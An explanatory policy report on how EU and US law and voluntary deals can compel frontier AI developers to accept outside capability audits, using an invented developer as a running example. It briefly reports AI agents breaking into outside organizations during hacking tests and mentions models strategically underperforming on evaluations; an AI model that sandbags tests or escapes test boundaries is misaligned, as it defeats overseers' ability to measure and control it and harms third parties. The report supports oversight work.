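# Compelling Frontier AI Developers to Submit to Capability Audits: Enforcement and Incentives

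## What is a capability audit, and why would a developer refuse one?

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Statutes often set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. In a capability audit, an outside evaluator tests such a model to find out what it can do, especially anything dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network on its own. The evaluator may be a public body like the UK's AI Security Institute or a private group like the nonprofit METR.

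So far, developers have mostly submitted to these tests voluntarily. Lawmakers have begun to change that. The European Union has the power to demand access to models, California has passed laws on private evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law. Any such law has to settle the penalty for refusing a test and how it compares with the consequences of a bad result. If refusing brings lighter consequences, the companies with the most worrying models have the most reason to refuse.

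### Two audits of one model

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework or the law. The auditor may never run the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal with contributors from several evaluators, uses "audit" to cover both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against standards. That is sensible as a plan for an industry, but a compliance audit and a capability audit can have opposite results for the same model.

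Larkfield, an invented developer, has a framework that commits it to run twenty hacking tasks before releasing any model, keep the logs, and hold the model back if it solves more than five. Its new model, Heron, solves two. A compliance auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff who ran the tasks, and finds that Larkfield kept its commitments. Then a capability evaluator gets a copy of Heron that no longer refuses hacking requests, gives it better software tools and three days instead of an hour, and finds that it solves fourteen. Neither auditor has made a mistake, because Larkfield did follow its framework, but its tests missed some of what Heron can do.

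The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "confirmatory" for a type of assessment that falls between these. The assessor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow from them, without applying independent methods. A narrow confirmatory review might well have passed Heron too.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) separates tests of what a system can do from tests for bad behavior, such as lying or taking on tasks nobody assigned. The second kind tests what researchers call alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend. A capability audit should give a very capable model an alarming score even if the model is well behaved.

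### What access lets an evaluator establish

With the least access, an evaluator can only send queries through an interface and read the replies, as any customer can. This is enough to study the product on sale, but it is a poor way to measure capability. When a model refuses to write malware, the evaluator learns about its safeguards and almost nothing about whether it could have written the malware. Evaluators therefore ask for copies with the safeguards turned down. In a post on outside hacking tests, OpenAI (2026) said it supplied such copies for the same reason, to measure underlying capability. Developers can also hand over checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training, so that testing starts well before the release date.

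Even then, low scores remain ambiguous. The evaluator may have used poor prompts or weak tools, or the model may have strategically underperformed, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems improve. Reading the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before an answer) can help to tell these cases apart. With access to the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), an evaluator can also train the model a little more to remove refusals or bring out a dormant skill, and can study its internal computation.

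The evaluator cannot tell from any of this whether the model being tested is the one the company will release, or whether the company has left out an embarrassing internal result. Checking requires access to records and people, and the list in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about one system. At the top level, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Even a law requiring the fullest audit now feasible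 therefore could not rule out deception by a determined company.

Audits also have a limit that no amount of access removes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the specific settings of the test. A model that breaks into a realistic network during a test has still shown that it can break into a network, but if it fails, someone else may later find a way to make it succeed.

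### Why "failing" is an odd word

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frontier safety policies that companies had published by then. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted, the company must sufficiently minimize the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, and eleven include security for the model weights. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

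A result that triggers duties like these is an adverse finding, which is the only sensible meaning of "failing" a capability audit. The finding describes the model, and the company may have broken no rule and told no lie. In one respect the company has succeeded, since it set out to build a more capable system and did. A model uses much the same skill to find flaws in a customer's software as in a stranger's. The company has done wrong if it told the public that the model lacked the ability, or if it releases the model without the safeguards it promised, but those are matters for a compliance audit.

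An adverse finding can still mean extra engineering, a restricted product or a missed launch, which gives a company reasons to prefer that nobody measure its models' capabilities.

### Reasons to say no

There is little direct evidence about developers' motives. The most direct account is Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the negotiations. They mostly described a fear of leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The concern could be sincere, because a safety finding can also be a trade secret. How a company trained a model, for example, is among the things an evaluator most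 needs to know and is also valuable to competitors.

Delay probably matters at least as much, though this is an inference from developers' incentives. The outside assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 run from six weeks to four months. They do not delay any release, but they give an idea of how long serious work takes. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet deployment dates. An outside evaluator whose approval a company needed before launch would presumably feel the same pressure.

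A developer may also refuse because of the cost. Audits take staff time, computing power and secure workspace, and higher levels of assurance cost more. Brundage and colleagues note that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones carry a burden that their competitors escape. Unlike most motives for refusing, this one can be partly removed by making audits compulsory, because a cost that falls on every rival is much less of a handicap.

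Legal exposure is harder to judge. A regulator or a plaintiff may later want to read an evaluator's report. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that in his account showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawyer for a company in that position might well advise against letting outsiders create more written records. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit lets a company document reasonable care, and that it also helps with insurers and government buyers. Both can be right, because the legal effect depends on whether the company expects a good report, which would help its defense, or a bad one, which could be used as evidence against it.

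The least respectable motive for refusing is not wanting the result on record. Once a test places a model above a threshold, the company's own policy obliges it to act, and it has to explain itself if it doesn't. Until someone runs the test properly, the company can say in good faith that it has no evidence of danger.

Some caution about testing comes from the risks of the test itself, such as handing over a capable hacking model with its safeguards lowered. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the boundaries of the test. Such risks may motivate a refusal, but when they justify one is a separate question.

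### The voluntary record

Developers have often agreed to audits. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. In its reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as assessors, and reported giving assessors early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

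These are a company's descriptions of its own conduct, but the claim that the tests help has some outside support. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers fixed before launch.

The arrangement is weak because access usually comes through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and the developer has substantial influence over timing, scope and publication. One contract that Reuters saw can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Evaluators also have to consider whether they will get another contract. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's evaluator laws, described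 what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Auditors can also get too little access even when no one has refused them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days on site, and that two further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

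### The September pledges and the White House Accord

That incident and others like it changed what developers were willing to promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

On September 29 the promise became an industry one, in a weaker form. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* recorded. The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

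1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its hacking, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

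The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it also lacks penalties, a supervising agency, qualifications for auditors, testing methods and any duty to publish. In the third layer, an outsider checks the company's controls, which makes it a compliance audit. The company itself measures what the model can do, as part of the first layer. On a literal reading, a signatory could honor every line of the Accord without letting any outsider run a capability test.

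Two of the six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since announced evaluators and linked them to the Accord. Reuters reported that as late as October 5, both companies were negotiating for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it sought no approval rights over the full text of reports.

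Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group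 of evaluators had warned against this sort of tie in an open letter.

OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators; OpenAI disputes this. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. Apollo and Transluce have published their terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

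OpenAI's embedded evaluation pilots go beyond what any law required, and the assessors are credible, but the program falls well short of what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the program as support for its commitments under the Accord, which is plausible, but left out Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The assessors cannot see the company's internal messaging, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The pilots concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they are not strictly capability audits, and on thezvi's reading none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

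Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how a disagreement over access would be handled. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally and that Transluce may not publish anything about. Transluce can request more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. After that, it can tell the public what it asked for and did not get.

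## How can the European Union compel access to a model?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand access to a model through a binding decision and fine a company that withholds it. The AI Act, a 2024 law, gives the Commission these powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. By contrast, if OpenAI turns down a request for more access, Transluce's last resort is to tell the public.

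The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm such as a biological incident or loss of control over AI. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

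Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask developers for access to their models. OpenAI voluntarily gave it access to a new model, but Anthropic came under pressure for not sharing Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried European officials. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says that once the Commission had the power to require access, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

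### From documents to the model

The Commission usually starts by requesting information under Article 91, which lets it require a provider to hand over technical documentation and anything else needed to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and a warning about fines.

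Documents can reveal only what the company already knows. Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells a model called Heron in the EU. Heron can solve fourteen hacking tasks, though Larkfield's logs show it solving only two. An Article 91 request would produce those logs, but someone would have to test Heron to discover that it can solve the other twelve.

The European Commission's published text of Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate the systemic risk it poses, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the Office.

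*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Act's powers as designed to escalate in sequence. That description fits the compliance ground better than the risk ground, which does not require that documents first prove inadequate. The risk ground also does not require any suspicion that the company has broken a rule, which suits a capability audit.

The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access. If the Commission requests access, it must give its reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for failing to comply.

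None of this amounts to a release condition, a rule that bars a company from deploying a model until an outsider has audited it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, came close to describing one in July 2026 when she said, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they reach the EU market. But the provider does that evaluation itself. The Commission may also test a model, but the company doesn't have to wait for it to do so before deploying.

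### What counts as access

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface through which software queries a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A company could argue for years about what those means include, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, settles much of that argument in the Commission's favor.

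Under the regulation, access may extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may be given the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can also request every level of access that the company's own employees have. METR's arrangement with Anthropic, by contrast, excludes the model's architecture. The regulation lists no exclusions, but access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

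The regulation also addresses inadequate access. The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so a provider cannot satisfy a request with a connection too slow to finish the tests. The provider must give access without undue delay and free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A provider that supplied a copy of Heron that still refused every hacking request would arguably break that rule if the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, though no court has yet interpreted the wording.

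The Commission may require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is probably because a developer who can read the test questions can prepare the next model for them. However, models have gone beyond the boundaries of outside tests before, and turning off the developer's logs removes one way of noticing this.

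The Commission can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic bar could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who have worked with the developers, and Christoph already calls the pool of qualified independent evaluators thin. A company may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

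Article 92 and the regulation concern the model and its infrastructure, and neither mentions interviewing staff or entering offices. According to Mondaq, the AI Office does have both powers over certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. A company's chatbot would seem to be such a product, so investigating it might let the Office enter premises that it could not enter when evaluating the underlying model, though this route is untested.

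### Restricting or withdrawing a model

After an adverse finding, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph explains that the provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make the commitments binding and declare that no further action is needed. Larkfield, for example, might promise to block hacking requests to Heron and limit the full model to vetted customers.

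Under the regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission needs a prima facie finding (one that holds on first examination) that the provider has infringed the Act.

These conditions are hard for the Commission to meet when a company refuses a test. The refusal may count as the infringement, since Article 92 obliges the provider to give access. But it does not show that the model poses an urgent risk, and the test might have been the best way to find out whether it does. The Commission would need other evidence, such as an incident, a whistleblower's account or the company's own documents.

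A rule of adverse inference, which treats a refusal as evidence that the test would have gone badly, would help compel access, but neither Article 92 nor the regulation contains one for model tests. The regulation does have a similar rule for documents. If a company fails to justify a confidentiality claim, the Commission may treat the documents as not confidential.

It is also uncertain whether the Commission could withdraw a model under Article 93 purely because its developer refused access. Christoph describes noncompliance as one trigger for corrective measures, so a refusal could start the process, but the Commission would still have to justify so severe a remedy. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that Regnier described withdrawal and recall as tools for "extreme cases".

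### The same maximum fine for refusal and for a breach

Article 101, in the European Commission's published text, allows a fine of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the same for each of four kinds of conduct, provided that the company acted intentionally or negligently:

1. Infringing the relevant provisions of the Act.
2. Failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
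3. Failing to comply with a measure under Article 93.
4. Failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier. The figures probably come from another article of the Act. Mondaq attributes them to Article 99(5), which covers misleading information that providers of AI systems give to national authorities and certification bodies.

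If Larkfield had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million either for failing to assess Heron's hacking risk properly or for keeping Heron from the evaluators. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The calculation uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which favors fast-growing companies. If Larkfield's turnover had tripled since then, the maximum fine would be 1% of its current turnover.

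Because the ceilings are equal, a company that has broken the rules cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing the test that would expose it. The actual fines could still differ, since the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It might fine a refusal lightly as a procedural matter, or heavily because it lasted for months and concealed a serious danger. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. There are no decisions yet on which to base a prediction.

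A refusal is also easier to prove than a substantive breach. To fine a refusal, the Commission has to show that it made a valid request and that the company failed, at least negligently, to provide access. To fine a substantive breach, it has to show what the company did wrong, and some of the evidence may be inside the model that the Commission could not test. So even if the fines were identical, a company hiding a breach might prefer to refuse access only if it thought refusing would cost it little.

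A bad test result is not one of the four kinds of conduct. If Larkfield has followed the rules and Heron turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can demand safeguards or restrict sales, but it can fine Larkfield only if Larkfield ignores the demand. Larkfield may therefore be choosing between a fine for refusing access and the business it would lose after an adverse finding. Article 101 does not require the fine to match that loss.

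### Can the Commission charge by the day?

A periodic penalty would suit a refusal better than a single fine because it grows until the company complies, but it is doubtful that the Commission can impose one on model providers. Article 101 lists factors for fixing the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation sets limitation periods for both. But the only sanction that Article 101 expressly empowers the Commission to impose is a fine, and a passing mention of periodic penalties is weak authority for imposing them.

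The Commission could perhaps get a similar effect by repeating its request and fining each new failure, but a court might treat the failures as a single continuing infringement. Either way, the fine depends partly on duration, so a long refusal should cost more than a short one.

A company is unlikely to escape a fine by waiting. The Commission normally has five years to impose one, but for continuing conduct the period starts only when the conduct ends. A request for access restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. These safeguards are sensible, but a model may be obsolete by the time the Commission finishes.

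The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, seems to have changed none of this. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Those rules concern uses of AI and are separate from the duties on model providers. The Commission's online text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 92 and 101. In May, while negotiations were still under way, Christoph also found that the package did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

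### The Code of Practice

Companies can demonstrate compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter asks providers of models with systemic risk to have qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to in-house testing. Exceptions include cases where the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or where the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The code comes closer to routine outside testing than anything in Article 92, but the company chooses the evaluator.

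*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of it.

According to the guidelines that Christoph describes, the Commission will place more trust in companies that sign the Code, while those that don't can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories presumably hope this will lower their fines, though the article does not guarantee it. Meta has not signed, but the Act's duties and the Commission's power to demand access still apply to it.

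### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

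Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the safety requests because officials were already in close dialogue with them.

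There is some doubt about how binding these requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. The stronger reading is that the requests were binding, because Mondaq treats Article 91 requests to model providers as legally binding, and Article 101 doesn't distinguish between simple and formal requests when it allows fines for ignoring them.

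In October attention turned to the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organizations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the Euronews report without independently verifying it, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

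In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson did not confirm the plan, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If that is accurate, the Commission had not yet used its Article 92 power to demand access to either company's models. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that it had not fined them either.

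Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

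The answer matters for capability audits because they are most useful before release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Article 92 does not explicitly limit evaluations to models already on sale. But if the official's position holds, a developer could probably resist a demand to test an early checkpoint, or a model used only internally, as long as the model stayed contained.

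The AI Office also has limited capacity to use the access it can demand. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen said in July that a planned expansion of the EU's evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity, should be operational by 2027.

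## What can United States law compel, and what would pending bills add?

The United States has no counterpart to the Commission's power to demand a model and test it. State laws mostly make developers publish information, and the main federal consumer agency can demand records and testimony. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would require the largest developers to give licensed private evaluators access and would fine developers that refuse up to $1 million a day. The bill's two lead sponsors may no longer agree on what it should contain.

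### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. With each new model, they also have to publish a report that discloses the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

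The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue. It covers a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework, but it does not list refusing an outside evaluator as a violation.

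A refusal could still violate SB 53 if the company had promised to allow the test. If Larkfield's framework commits it to having an outside laboratory test every new model, refusing to let the laboratory test Heron would violate the framework. But Larkfield writes its own framework and could have made a vaguer promise. The law therefore puts more pressure on companies that volunteer for testing than on those that never offer it.

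New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to have outsiders test their models, or even audit their compliance. Early versions of both bills required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passage.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. They appear to be compliance audits, which Larkfield could pass despite its weak tests.

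California may eventually require more. It has already passed two laws on private evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Governor Gavin Newsom called for expert recommendations by November 2026 in Executive Order N-9-26. A governor can direct state agencies, but requiring developers to submit to testing, and fining those that refuse, would almost certainly need new legislation.

### What federal agencies can already demand

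The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has two main ways to get information from an unwilling company. One is section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order a company to file a special report even if it doesn't suspect the company of wrongdoing. A company that still hasn't filed thirty days after a notice of default owes a daily penalty. The statute set the penalty at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

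When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, physical items, written answers and testimony. If a company ignores the demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, as there is no automatic fine. A company that defies the court's order risks being held in contempt.

Either method could get the FTC Larkfield's logs, but neither expressly allows it to run new experiments on Heron. The FTC might argue that a model's weights are a record and demand a copy. A court would probably have to decide whether weights count as a record, and the FTC would still need people able to test the model.

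The FTC can also act against deceptive promises. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It would be a fairly easy case if Larkfield advertised that independent evaluators had tested Heron when it had turned them away. The September pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the White House Accord, would be harder cases, because a company that made a pledge sincerely and later changed its mind could argue that it had misled nobody.

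A company's first FTC deception case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but the order may be more useful for compelling audits. FTC settlements over privacy and data security often require outside assessments for many years, and each violation of an order can cost a company more than $50,000. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. The FTC could therefore obtain something like a compulsory audit, but only from a company it had first accused of breaking the law.

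The clearest existing power to test a model may come from discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial in a civil lawsuit. Federal rules let a party inspect, copy, test or sample an opponent's electronic information, and California's rules are similar. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California could ask to test a model relevant to its claims. If OpenAI disobeyed a court order to allow the test, the judge could treat the disputed facts as established against it, a strong form of adverse inference. OpenAI could object that the request was disproportionate or would expose trade secrets. Discovery also requires a lawsuit, which usually comes after something has gone wrong, so it cannot replace routine testing.

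In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to order developers to report the results of their own safety tests. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration later placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of June 2026, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Export controls can restrict who gets a model, and the threat of them might persuade a company to cooperate, but they don't require it to admit an evaluator.

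The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the federal government, depends on developers' cooperation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the center's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as voluntary.

### Who could audit a developer under the FRONTIER Act?

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It reworks the frontier AI provisions of a much broader draft they published in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

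The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own framework. The developer must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. It may not tie the auditor's payment to the audit's result.

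A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO judges whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows them. The framework and safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through one incident such as a cyberattack.

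An IVO could therefore criticize Larkfield for running weak tests even though Larkfield ran every test it had promised. This makes the assessment more demanding than a compliance audit, but the bill does not expressly require the IVO to test the model itself.

The IVO could probably do so. On request, it gets timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for its work. License applicants must also describe their benchmarks and methods, so an IVO whose approved plan included hacking tests would have a strong claim to run them on Heron.

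To resist handing over its weights, Larkfield could point to the bill's clause limiting state laws, which specifically mentions access to models, weights, training data and source code. The IVO's access clause mentions none of them, so Larkfield could argue that Congress would have listed weights if it had meant IVOs to have them. That argument looks weak, because "systems" naturally includes the model, but it might delay a test. The Under Secretary's regulations, which must set minimum requirements for assessments, could settle the point in advance.

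Any security measures the company imposes on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must report any material limit on its access. It sends its assessment to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first. Evaluators working under voluntary contracts have had to negotiate for much weaker rights than these.

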